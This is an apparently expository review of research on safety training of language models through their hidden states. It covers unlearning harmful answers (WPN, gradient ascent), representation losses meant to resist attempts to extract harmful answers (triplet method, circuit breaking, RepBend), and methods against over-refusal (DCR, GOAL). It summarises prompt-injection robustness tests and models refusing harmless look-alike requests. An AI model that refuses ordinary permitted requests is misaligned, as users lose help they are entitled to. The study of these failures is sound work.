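Clark also trained adapters for five other values. The adapters beat both kinds of prompt on four of the five, but results varied widely between runs. The friendliness score, for example, was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1. With the default settings, the honesty adapter beat simple prompts on all five models tested with up to four billion parameters, but most runs on larger models failed. The best run on Gemma-3-12B scored 43.9, compared with 17.2 for prompting, while the best on Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.4, compared with 19.9 for prompting.

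The loss on hidden states was not enough by itself. In separate runs on Gemma-3-1B, the full method scored 21.4, and removing the limit on total variation cut the score to 5.2. When Clark applied preference losses such as DPO directly to hidden states, the model's outputs collapsed, which Clark attributes partly to the lack of any constraint to keep the text coherent.

The method may also miss information that the response draws from earlier prompt tokens through attention, which Clark leaves to future work.

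The main test measures only the choice between "yes" and "no", so it doesn't show whether the adapter makes longer answers more honest. Clark bounds how often whole responses can differ from the original model's by adding up the per-token limits. Even at the lowest limit of 9.5%, the sum passes 100% at the eleventh token, so the bound guarantees nothing for responses of eleven or more tokens.

The paper includes free-text answers for one dilemma, in which an employee considers telling a white lie about being late. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, recommended the lie at all three settings. The log-odds of "yes" were 1.13 at the honest setting, 0.63 without steering and 1.00 at the dishonest setting, so steering in either direction made the model more likely to recommend the lie. Clark describes the change in scores as monotonic (only rising or only falling), but these scores fall and then rise.

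## Replacing harmful answers with an n-pair loss

Chen and colleagues presented WPN at ECAI, a European AI conference, in October 2024. Unlike Clark's adapter, which learned from prompts alone, WPN trains on answers, moving the pooled vector of a model's response toward a harmless answer and away from harmful ones. The team used models from OPT and GPT-Neo, two open families trained only to predict text, so the models had never learned to refuse. With at most 2.7 billion parameters, the models they used are now mainly of historical interest.

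### From the dataset to the training prompts

The questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotated collection described earlier. Chen and colleagues prepared the data in five steps:

1. They dropped questions that had only harmless answers.
2. Where a question had only harmful answers, they got a harmless one from another model.
3. The model they were about to train answered every remaining question.
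4. A judge model, beaver-dam-7b, read each question with its answer and labelled the answer harmful or harmless.
5. They took 500 of the questions that had drawn a harmful answer as the training set.

Because the selection depends on the model's own answers, each of the six models had its own pool of harmful-answer questions. Their scores therefore don't come from a common test.

After the model had trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.000002, the judge labelled its new answers to three sets of prompts. These were the training prompts, held-out prompts that had also drawn a harmful answer, and prompts that had drawn a harmless one. Before training, the shares of harmless answers on these sets were 0%, 0% and 100%, because the prompts were grouped by the model's original answers.

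Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used a judge from the same project and noted that it was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. This training should make the judge accurate on these questions, but it also means that WPN pulls answers toward the kind of text the judge was trained to accept. A second judge with different training data would therefore have been useful.

### Gradient ascent as a baseline

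Chen and colleagues compared WPN with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy on a harmful answer and changes the weights in the direction that makes the answer less likely:

new weights = old weights + λ × gradient,

where λ is the learning rate. If the model gives the next harmful token a probability of p, the gradient pushes that token's score down with a force of 1 − p. The force is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.99 at a probability of 0.01, so it is strongest when the token has almost disappeared. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they would make a sensible answer.

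Yao and colleagues applied this method to OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, but the model still answered harmfully. After about 1,000 batches, it responded to the harmful prompts they show with only blank space. It also answered ordinary questions with nonsense, so their full method adds a KL term on such questions. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that some versions of gradient ascent also needed a carefully tuned cap to keep the gradient from exploding.

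Chen and colleagues ran gradient ascent with and without a KL term, but they list only one set of training settings. If those settings also apply to the baselines, they made 150 gradient ascent updates to OPT-1.3B, while Yao and colleagues made 1,000 at ten times the learning rate. This difference could explain why Chen and colleagues measured a harmless rate of only 84.4% on the training prompts for the version with a KL term, when Yao and colleagues had cut harmful answers to 1%. Longer training might have removed more harmful answers, but it might also have damaged the model more.

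### Harmless rates

The first three columns of figures cover the training prompts. All figures are percentages of answers that the judge labelled harmless.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with KL | WPN | WPN, held-out prompts | WPN, prompts first answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 67.7 | 68.6 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 98.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.0 | 84.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 98.1 |
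| OPT-2.7B | 65.6 | 93.5 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 95.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 66.0 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 91.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 83.3 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 70.5 | 71.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 87.3 |

WPN had the highest rate on three of the six models and the lowest on the two larger GPT-Neo models. The best result, the 95.8% given in the paper's abstract, comes from training prompts. That model's rate was slightly higher on held-out prompts, and the largest drop for any model was 5.4 points, so memorising the training prompts can't account for much of the effect. But the held-out prompts come from the same collection and don't test other kinds of request.

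After training, the models produced harmful answers to between 2% and 13% of the prompts they had previously answered harmlessly. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, the rate was 13.2% with WPN and 4.8% with plain gradient ascent.

It is unclear why WPN worked better on OPT. The two model families used different similarity measures, and no run tested either family with the other's measure. The effect of model size is also uncertain, because the largest models received five times as many updates.

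Chen and colleagues also tried to bypass the training with three kinds of prompt injection, which alter the wording of the prompt. The share of harmless answers ranged from 55.0% on GPT-Neo 1.3B to 95.1% on OPT-2.7B. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but they give no rates for the untrained models or for gradient ascent under the same attacks. GPT-Neo 2.7B gave harmless answers 80.6% of the time on the altered prompts, compared with 64.4% on the original training prompts, so the attacks were a weak test of that model's robustness.

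### General ability

Chen and colleagues say in the abstract that WPN lowers average accuracy on nine standard tests by less than 2%, and they repeat this claim for the OPT models in the results, but their figures contradict it.

| Model | Original | Gradient ascent with KL | WPN | Change with WPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.7 | 36.9 | 40.1 | −2.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 48.7 | −2.8 |
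| OPT-2.7B | 53.8 | 45.9 | 49.5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.4 | 34.1 | 42.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 49.7 | 44.1 | 50.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 52.3 | 43.0 | 52.3 | 0.0 |

(For gradient ascent with KL on GPT-Neo 1.3B, the paper prints an average of 48.1, but the nine scores average 44.1.)

The mean change over all six models is −1.7 points, so the claim holds for the two families together, but the mean for OPT alone is −3.2 points. Most of the nine tests are multiple choice, and random guessing would give an average score of about 31. OPT-125M started only about 12 points above that, so its 2.6-point loss was more than a fifth of its lead over random guessing.

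The GPT-Neo averages stayed stable because gains on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, offset losses on other tasks. The three models gained 7.7, 7.5 and 4.9 points on LAMBADA but lost 5, 5 and 4 points on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. Without LAMBADA, their averages would have fallen by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points. The OPT models lost between 6 and 9 points on LAMBADA, so WPN doesn't reliably improve last-word prediction.

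Even so, WPN kept a higher average than either form of gradient ascent on every model, which is the most consistent result in the paper. Plain gradient ascent reduced OPT-125M's average to 31.5, about the level of guessing, and its LAMBADA score to zero.

Chen and colleagues' combined score weights accuracy at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, so one point of accuracy counts as much as four points of harmlessness. They justify the weights by noting that accuracy never passed 55% while harmless rates reached 95.8%. But the weights favour the method that changes the model least. The untrained OPT-2.7B scores 43.0 with a harmless rate of zero, while the same model scores 42.1 after gradient ascent.

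With these weights, WPN has the best score on five of the six models when the harmless rate is measured on the training prompts. With equal weights it would be best on four, because gradient ascent with KL would score higher on OPT-2.7B.

### What the trained models write

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, list the answers their judge should accept as harmless, including blank space, random words and remarks on an unrelated subject. A model that has stopped answering questions can therefore have a high harmless rate, so the rate doesn't measure whether answers are useful.

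Chen and colleagues print four readable answers from OPT-1.3B after WPN training. Asked how to start robbing cars, the model responds that it isn't sure and suggests a lawyer or the police. Asked where to get a venomous snake to release at work, it recommends speaking to the employer, then adds that no US law forbids the plan. Asked for help with a false accusation, it lists rules for posting in an online forum. The answers are milder than the original model's, but the trained model does not consistently refuse.

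Chen and colleagues used perplexity for a larger sample of 1,500 answers. They set the perplexity of blank answers to 500, because the actual value is close to 1 and would make those answers look excellent, and limited all other values to between 1.2 and 1,000. A model with one blank answer in five and a perplexity of 10 on the rest would average 108. The averages therefore depend heavily on how many answers are blank or garbled. WPN had lower averages than gradient ascent, which fits the printed examples.

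### Asking the untrained model again

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time. Chen and colleagues selected training prompts that had drawn a harmful answer on a single try. If every prompt had a 50% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the untrained model's harmless rate on the selected prompts would rise from 0% to 50% on a second try. If some prompts always drew harmful answers and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 0%. The true rate lies somewhere between these two figures, and finding it would require a second round of answers from the untrained model.

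The results give some reason to suspect a common cause of this kind. Twelve of the 18 combinations of model and method, including WPN on all three GPT-Neo models, have a harmless rate between 62% and 69% on held-out prompts.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. If only chance separated two rounds of answers, then on average as many prompts would switch from harmless to harmful as from harmful to harmless. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, 62.1% of the held-out harmful prompts switched to harmless, and 13.2% of the harmless ones switched to harmful. The numbers of prompts switching each way would be equal only if the untrained model had answered about 18% of all prompts harmfully. Chen and colleagues don't report that share, but Yao and colleagues measured 47% and 53% for OPT-1.3B on two samples from the same collection.

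If the untrained GPT-Neo 1.3B also answered half of the prompts harmfully, then WPN cut its overall harmful rate from 50% to about 26%. Under the same assumption, OPT-1.3B's rate fell from 50% to about 3%. These estimates use both groups of prompts, which avoids the inflated contrast with a base rate of zero.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether their models sampled tokens or always chose the most likely one. If they always chose the most likely one, the untrained model would repeat its first answers, and a suitable control would be a model trained briefly on unrelated text. Yao and colleagues ran such a test with novels. OPT-2.7B's rate of harmful answers to unseen harmful prompts fell from 52.5% to 16%, although the novels contained no safe answers to imitate. The sample answers from their smaller OPT model read like fragments of fiction. Llama 2 7B's rate barely changed, from 51.5% to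 52.5%.

### The missing fine-tuning baseline

WPN trains on a harmless answer to each prompt as well as a harmful one, while gradient ascent trains only on harmful answers. The comparison therefore can't show whether WPN's advantage comes from contrasting the vectors or just from having good answers to learn from. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 harmless answers would have distinguished these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not run it.

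Two other studies fine-tuned models on answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the share of the models' answers to unseen prompts that were harmful. Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, using their moderation model as the judge, and Liu and colleagues tested the other three models, using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 38% | 3% |
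| OPT-2.7B | 58% | 16.5% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.5% | 51% | 1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced falls ranging from 4 to 41.5 points, so these figures can't replace the missing baseline. For OPT-2.7B, they imply that fine-tuning made at least 72% of the previously harmful answers harmless. WPN's held-out rate on that model was 83.1%, a modest lead given that the judges and training settings differed. Fine-tuning on novels had worked about as well as fine-tuning on safe answers, which suggests that OPT-2.7B gives fewer harmful answers after almost any further training.

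The evidence for WPN is stronger on OPT-1.3B. Ordinary fine-tuning left 38% of answers harmful, compared with an estimated 3% for WPN. Yao and colleagues also trained this model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly, and 7.5% of its answers were still harmful. A direct comparison might therefore favour WPN, but nobody has published one.

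Chen and colleagues left out variants of gradient ascent that don't produce blank space. Yao and colleagues added a term that trains the model to give an unrelated but grammatical answer to each harmful prompt. On OPT-1.3B, this variant left 7% of answers to unseen prompts harmful and kept the wording varied. Replacing the unrelated answers with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it" left 3% harmful. The unrelated-answer variant isn't dependable, because it produced mostly repeated characters on OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B, but on OPT-1.3B it would have been a stronger baseline for WPN than plain gradient ascent.

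Liu and colleagues take a different approach, called SKU. They train a copy of the model to be more harmful, partly using harmful answers paired with the wrong questions, and then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model. On OPT-2.7B, the share of harmful answers to unseen prompts fell from 58% to 4%, and perplexity on ordinary prompts improved from 31.5 to 25.5. However, the model's answers to ordinary prompts changed a great deal, with a measure of their similarity to the original model's answers falling from 0.85 to −1.30.

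A trainer could isolate the contribution of the contrastive loss with a few runs on the same 500 prompts:

- cross-entropy on the harmless answers alone
- DPO on the harmless and harmful answers
- a loss that pulls the response's vector toward the harmless answer's, with no harmful answers to push away from

If the first run matched WPN, neither the vectors nor the negatives would be necessary. The difference between the third run and WPN would measure what the negatives add.

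### Later work

No replication of WPN, or direct successor that applies a contrastive loss to the pooled vector of the model's own response, had been found by October 2026. A full search of the papers that cite WPN could still reveal one.

The most similar methods each differ from WPN in at least one central part. *Contrastive Unlearning*, a forerunner that Chen and colleagues cite, contrasts the vectors of examples to forget with those of the remaining examples, and is used mainly in image classification. Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss on exchanges supplied in advance, whereas WPN starts from the model's own answer.

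*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) keeps the pairing of good and toxic answers but drops the pooled vector. It uses ordinary fine-tuning on the good answers and penalises individual tokens in the toxic ones. A separate coefficient sets the penalty's strength, so a trainer can switch the penalty off and measure what the toxic answers contribute.

Other researchers have kept working on removing harmful answers but have not compared their methods with WPN. *SafeLLM* (2025) compares its method with three earlier methods, Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU, on models with six to seven billion parameters. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) again uses PKU-SafeRLHF and the SKU baseline, but with 40,000 harmful examples, 80 times as many prompts as Chen and colleagues used.

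## Separating harmful from harmless requests

Unlike WPN, three later methods start from prompts or exchanges that are already labelled, and train the model to represent harmful and harmless ones differently. The triplet method of Simko and colleagues aims to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, including disguised ones. DCR and GOAL, both from 2026, address the opposite error, over-refusal.

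### Four relations between hidden states

Simko and colleagues run each exchange (a prompt with its response) through two copies of the model. One copy is frozen, and the other learns through adapters. If the frozen copy's hidden states are the old states and the trained copy's are the new ones, the method aims for four relations:

- New benign states stay close to the old ones, so that ordinary behaviour survives.
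- New harmful states move away from the old ones, which would still lead to harmful text.
- New harmful states gather together, so that the model gives them all much the same response, such as a refusal, instead of a detailed answer.
- New benign states keep their distance from new harmful ones.

Two triplet losses cover all four. Both use the average of the new harmful states in the batch, one as the positive and the other as the negative.

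| Anchor | Positive | Negative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful state | Average new harmful state | Old state of the same exchange | 1,500 |
| New benign state | Old state of the same exchange | Average new harmful state | 500 |

Suppose a new harmful state is 400 units from the average and 900 from its old position. Its loss is 400 − 900 + 1,500 = 1,000, and the loss reaches zero once the state is 1,500 units farther from its old position than from the average. The full loss is the sum of the benign triplet loss weighted by 0.5, the harmful triplet loss weighted by 0.4, and a KL term on benign text weighted by 0.9.

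The harmful loss only requires the harmful states to leave their old positions and end up near one another. It doesn't determine where they gather, so the model may refuse or produce nonsense when it is in these new states.

If the "balanced" mix of Euclidean and cosine distance gives both equal weight, the cosine part has little effect, because it can't exceed 2 while the margins are in the hundreds.

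The paper does not specify whether the loss compares states token by token or pools them first. It defines a text's representation as a matrix with one row per token, but its distance functions take single vectors, and it does not describe how to get from one to the other. The choice affects the average harmful state, because without pooling the average at position 20 would mix the 20th tokens of unrelated texts, while mean pooling could cancel out movements in opposite directions within a text. Anyone repeating the work would have to get this step from the released code.

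Training used hidden states from layers 20 to 31, taken from 10,000 benign chats and 10,000 harmful exchanges. A second version adds harder examples, because an aligned model usually refuses a plain harmful request and its hidden states may then reveal little about how it would comply. In this version, 30% of the harmful states come from passes in which a small temporary module pushes the model toward complying.

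### Circuit breaking and RepBend as special cases

The loss for circuit breaking is

α‖h_b − h′_b‖² + β max(0, cos(h_h, h′_h)),

where h is an old state, h′ is a new one, and the subscripts mark benign and harmful text. The first term holds benign states in place. The second turns harmful states away from their old direction until the two are at right angles, and then stops. Simko and colleagues point out that this is close to the 2006 loss of Hadsell and colleagues, whose push also stops at a margin.

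The triplet method reduces to this loss when the distance from a benign state to the harmful average and the distance from a harmful state to that average are both set to zero. The remaining distance is squared Euclidean for benign text and cosine, with a margin of 1, for harmful text. For example, if a harmful state has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its old version, the cosine distance is 0.4 and the triplet loss is max(0, 0 − 0.4 + 1) = 0.6, which equals the similarity.

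RepBend's loss, apart from a KL term, is

½‖h_b − h′_b‖ − α‖h_h − h′_h‖ − β × (average cosine similarity among the new harmful states).

The last term pulls the harmful states together, which circuit breaking does not do. In triplet form, the average harmful state is the positive and the old harmful state is the negative. The margin is so large that the loss never reaches zero, just as RepBend has no stopping point.

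The match is looser than the one for circuit breaking because the proof replaces the average similarity between pairs of states with their average similarity to the mean. For vectors of length 1, these two quantities rise and fall together but are not equal, so the strength of the pull differs.

| Relation | Circuit breaking | RepBend | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign states stay near their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
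| Harmful states leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states gather together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benign states stay away from harmful ones | No | No | Yes |

### Robustness of the triplet method

In every test, Llama 3 8B trained with the triplet method resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers at least as well as it did when trained with circuit breaking or RepBend. Each test used only 41 to 80 harmful requests. In the hardest test, two judge models gave widely different failure rates for the trained models. Simko and colleagues suggest that one judge's ratings tend to depend on an answer's opening words, so it counts an answer as harmful even when the rest is incoherent. The harder training examples improved the result by one judge's ratings and worsened it by the other's.

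The ablations (tests that remove parts of the method) do not clearly show that keeping benign states away from harmful ones helps. Removing this separation term from the loss made the model less robust in some tests and more robust in others. A version without the separation term or the term that gathers harmful states together performed about as well as circuit breaking, so most of the improvement seems to come from gathering harmful states under a loss with a margin.

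Simko and colleagues also tested whether the change in hidden states carries over to new wordings. They translated harmful exchanges into five languages and varied their capitalisation. For each exchange, they took the version whose hidden states had moved least in training, measured by Euclidean distance, and divided that movement by the original's. A ratio of 1 would mean that even this version had moved as far as the original. The average ratio was 0.80 for the triplet method, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.63 for circuit breaking. This supports the idea that a loss on hidden states generalises across wordings, but the ratio measures changes in the states, not in the model's answers.

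Results on Mistral 7B were weaker. One judge rated the triplet method somewhat better than circuit breaking, but the other rated it worse, and only slightly better than the untrained model. Simko and colleagues reused all the Llama settings, including the margins, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference.

### Effects on ability

The triplet method and circuit breaking barely affected Llama 3 8B's general ability, but RepBend damaged its writing. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and has written and multiple-choice versions.

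| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA, written | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 63.7 | 46.4 | 36.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 75.4 | 63.6 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| RepBend | 49.1 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| Triplet method | 74.3 | 63.9 | 45.7 | 40.8 |
| Triplet method, harder examples | 74.9 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 43.0 |

Most of the damage did not show up in multiple-choice scores. RepBend lost only 3.5 points on MMLU and gained nearly 5 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but it lost a third of its GSM8K score and almost all of its score for written answers.

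In the printed answers, the model started a sum about ants and bugs in a garden correctly, then produced a string of meaningless syllables. It did the same with a problem about a hunter's wolves and cougars. Simko and colleagues call these answers over-refusals, since the model seems to have treated harmless questions as harmful ones. They warn that their own method could fail in the same way, because a model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one may produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

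RepBend does not always cause this damage, though. The comparison used models released by RepBend's creators, and on Mistral 7B the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 41.8 to 42.2. No method changed any of Mistral's scores by more than about four points.

These ability tests do not focus on harmless requests that look harmful, and the benign training data were ordinary chats. The results therefore do not show how often a model trained with the triplet method would treat such requests as harmful.

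### Why refusals spread

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about software, but it shares words with harmful ones. Lu and colleagues studied how safety training leads a model to refuse such look-alikes. They fine-tuned three models that had no previous safety training on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of look-alikes. Refusal rates for harmful prompts and look-alikes rose together during training. For part of the run, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a request to describe a hurricane.

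A training step on one prompt affects others because they all share the same weights. If the step trains the model on prompt x, the log-probabilities of the first token after another prompt x′ change by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × g(x),

where η is the learning rate. The vector g(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores at x. K(x′, x), known as the neural tangent kernel, determines how far the change carries over to the scores at x′, and A(x′) converts scores into log-probabilities.

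Each entry of K is the dot product of two gradients, one for a token's score at x′ and one for a token's score at x. In a model with only two weights, for example, the gradient of the score for "Sorry" might be (2, 1) at a harmful prompt, (2, 0) at a look-alike and (0, 1) at an ordinary prompt. A step of 0.1 along the harmful prompt's gradient raises that prompt's score by 0.5, but it also raises the look-alike's score by 0.4 and the ordinary prompt's by 0.1, even though the step used only the harmful prompt.

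A full kernel has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so Lu and colleagues approximate it from the most likely tokens and part of the weights, then reduce it to a single number, its norm. They found a high norm between harmful prompts and look-alikes, using 25 of each, and it stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. The norm discards the signs of the entries, so it measures how strongly one prompt affects another but not whether the effect favours a refusal.

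*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao et al., 2026), which introduced GOAL, provides evidence that training on harmful prompts can push a model towards refusing harmless look-alikes. The paper derives a condition under which a small enough training step on harmful prompts must increase the log-probability of refusing a look-alike relative to that of answering it helpfully. Between 70% and 84% of look-alikes met the condition, depending on the model and the stage of training. The prompts in this test were not in the training data.

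### Contrastive training before safety training

DCR adds a short contrastive stage before ordinary safety training. Lu and colleagues used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the latter taken from XSTest, a hand-written benchmark for over-refusal. They applied circle loss to a middle layer and froze all later layers. The loss pulls together the representations of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups. Lu and colleagues do not state how they reduce a prompt's hidden states to one vector. The stage lasts two or three epochs, or about 50 to 70 updates, and takes less than a minute, compared with 18 to 24 minutes for the safety training that follows.

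The loss acts on hidden states, while the spread of refusals depends on gradients. To connect the two, Lu and colleagues claim an upper bound on the kernel. If h and h′ are the two prompts' states at the contrastive layer, the bound is

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c h′ᵀQh + √c τ(‖J′‖ + ‖J‖) + τ² + Δ.

J and J′ are the gradients of the two states with respect to the weights of the earlier layers. The term h′ᵀQh is a dot product in which the matrix Q gives some directions more weight than others. The bound rests on four assumptions:

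- The later layers amplify a change in the hidden state by a limited amount, which sets c.
- J is almost a linear function of the state itself. Q comes from this linear function, and Δ covers the error.
- The later layers stay frozen or hardly change during the contrastive stage.
- The gradient of the token scores with respect to the later layers' own weights has a norm of at most τ.

If the later layers are frozen, τ is zero and the bound shrinks to c h′ᵀQh + Δ. Making the two states less similar would then limit how far refusals can spread.

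The proof does not establish this bound. It shows that ‖J′‖‖J‖ and h′ᵀQh are both no larger than a third quantity and concludes that the first is no larger than the second, but this does not follow. The bound also can't hold in general, because h′ᵀQh can be negative, while ‖J′‖‖J‖ is always at least zero.

Two further steps are doubtful. First, Lu and colleagues argue that because circle loss reduces the ordinary cosine similarity, h′ᵀQh will also fall unless Q is highly unusual. But if Q counts the first direction three times as much as the second, and h is (1, 1), moving h′ from (0, 1) to (1, −1) lowers the cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0 and raises h′ᵀQh from 1 to 2. Second, the assumption that τ is zero covers only the contrastive stage. If the later safety training updates the later layers, as is usual, the terms containing τ return at the stage when refusals spread.

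The case for DCR rests on measurements. After the contrastive stage, the kernel value between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was much lower, and the values for other pairs changed only slightly. However, the look-alikes came from XSTest, and the model had just trained on them.

### Over-refusal after DCR

Lu and colleagues compared DCR with four alternatives that use the same safety training. The first is that training alone, and the second adds the XSTest look-alikes to the safety data. The other two, Surgical and SCANS, adjust a trained model's hidden states while it runs by adding or removing directions linked to refusal.

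Compliance is the share of look-alikes that a model answers instead of refusing. DCR reached 93% to 98% compliance on XSTest but had been trained on those prompts, so the table gives the average over the four other benchmarks (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest). Safety is the share of safe responses to 938 harmful prompts. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the model's response to one from the model with only safety training, so 50 means no difference.

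| | Safety training only | Look-alikes added | Surgical | SCANS | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance | 77.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety | 72 | 77 | 78 | 65 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality | 50.0 | 50.1 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compliance | 72.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, quality | 50.0 | 49.9 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
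| Llama 3 8B, compliance | 81.8 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 88.3 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 93 | 91 | 91 | 88 | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B, quality | 50.0 | 49.7 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 46.0 |

DCR raised compliance by 10 to 16 points over safety training alone and lowered safety by at most two points. The second column is the most informative comparison because that method uses the same 250 look-alikes as DCR. Using them in a contrastive stage helped all three models, while adding them to the safety data helped only Qwen2.5-7B.

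The compliance figures come from a filter that searches for refusal phrases. For the smallest model, Lu and colleagues repeated the count with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges and found similar rates for DCR, except on OKTest, where they were higher. That model's OR-Bench compliance is reported inconsistently, as 83% in the main results but 93% in two later comparisons with the same settings. The higher figure would raise its average from 88.3 to 90.8.

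The effect on ability varied between models. Across five multiple-choice tests, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but rose by 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Response quality fell for the two larger models.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, lengthening the contrastive stage from one epoch to five raised average compliance from 85% to 91% but lowered quality to 44.3. Compliance also depended on the number of harmful prompts, and was 83.5% with 250 instead of 500. Lu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the figures for the smallest model may be somewhat optimistic.

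### GOAL

GOAL combines contrastive learning with safety training in a single stage, adding two components to ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers.

The first method changes the gradients of the look-alikes. The gradients of harmful examples resemble one another, probably because refusals are repetitive, and most of their size lies in a few directions. Chen and colleagues find the ten main directions before training. At each training step, they remove the part of a look-alike's gradient that lies along them. If the only such direction were (1, 0, 0), a gradient of (3, 4, 0) would become (0, 4, 0). Learning to answer a look-alike then no longer moves the weights along the directions in which the model learns to refuse.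 The harmful examples keep their full gradients, so training on them still pushes the model toward refusing look-alikes.

The second component, with a weight of 0.1, is a Circle loss that separates harmful prompts from look-alikes. It uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer. Each update covers only four examples, so the program compares new states with up to 64 stored states from each group. The margin is 0.25, as in DCR, but the scale is 80 instead of 16, which concentrates the loss more on the hardest pairs. GOAL also keeps the original weights of Circle loss, unlike DCR's published formula.

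The paper describes this state as the last token of a "sample" but doesn't specify whether the sample ends with the prompt or the training answer. If it ends with the prompt, separating the two groups could directly affect refusals. If it ends with the answer, the state follows a refusal in one group and a helpful reply in the other, so the model could separate the groups by their answers without learning anything about the prompts.

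Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all old models that had already received safety training. They also report supporting results on the more recent Qwen3-8B. The table gives average compliance, as judged by GPT-5.1, on OKTest and CoCoNot, the two over-refusal benchmarks that supplied no training prompts.

| | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
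| Original model | 70.3 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 77.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Contrastive loss added | 83.0 | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| Gradient change added | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Both added (GOAL) | 87.7 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| DCR | 82.6 | 89.0 | 86.4 |

The contrastive loss alone improved Gemma by about five points but made almost no difference to the Llama models. Adding it to the gradient change improved all three models by another two to three points. The gradient change contributed more than the contrastive loss in every case. On the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on data that included helpful answers to 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

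That last result differs from what Lu and colleagues found when they added look-alikes to safety data. The mix of examples may explain the difference. GOAL's data had one look-alike for every two harmful prompts, while theirs had one for every four, among 20,000 ordinary instructions. Their models also had no earlier safety training, so they had few refusals to unlearn.

DCR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both Llama models, but the test was unequal. Chen and colleagues applied it to models that already refused too often, whereas DCR was designed as a step before safety training. They drew DCR's look-alikes from the same three benchmarks as GOAL's but otherwise kept DCR's original settings.

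GOAL had little effect on safety or general ability. On 516 harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 97.5% to 98.8% on Gemma, fell from 99.8% to 98.6% on Llama 2 7B, and stayed at 99.8% on Llama 2 13B. No model lost more than 0.7 points on any of four multiple-choice tests.

### Middle or final layer

DCR applies its contrastive loss to a middle layer because Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid changing too many weights. Chen and colleagues apply GOAL's loss to the last layer, reasoning that the final state directly determines the next token. They also plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 and found that harmful prompts and look-alikes formed visibly separate groups around layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. If the later layers merge the two groups again, a loss at layer 13 could separate them there without affecting the output.

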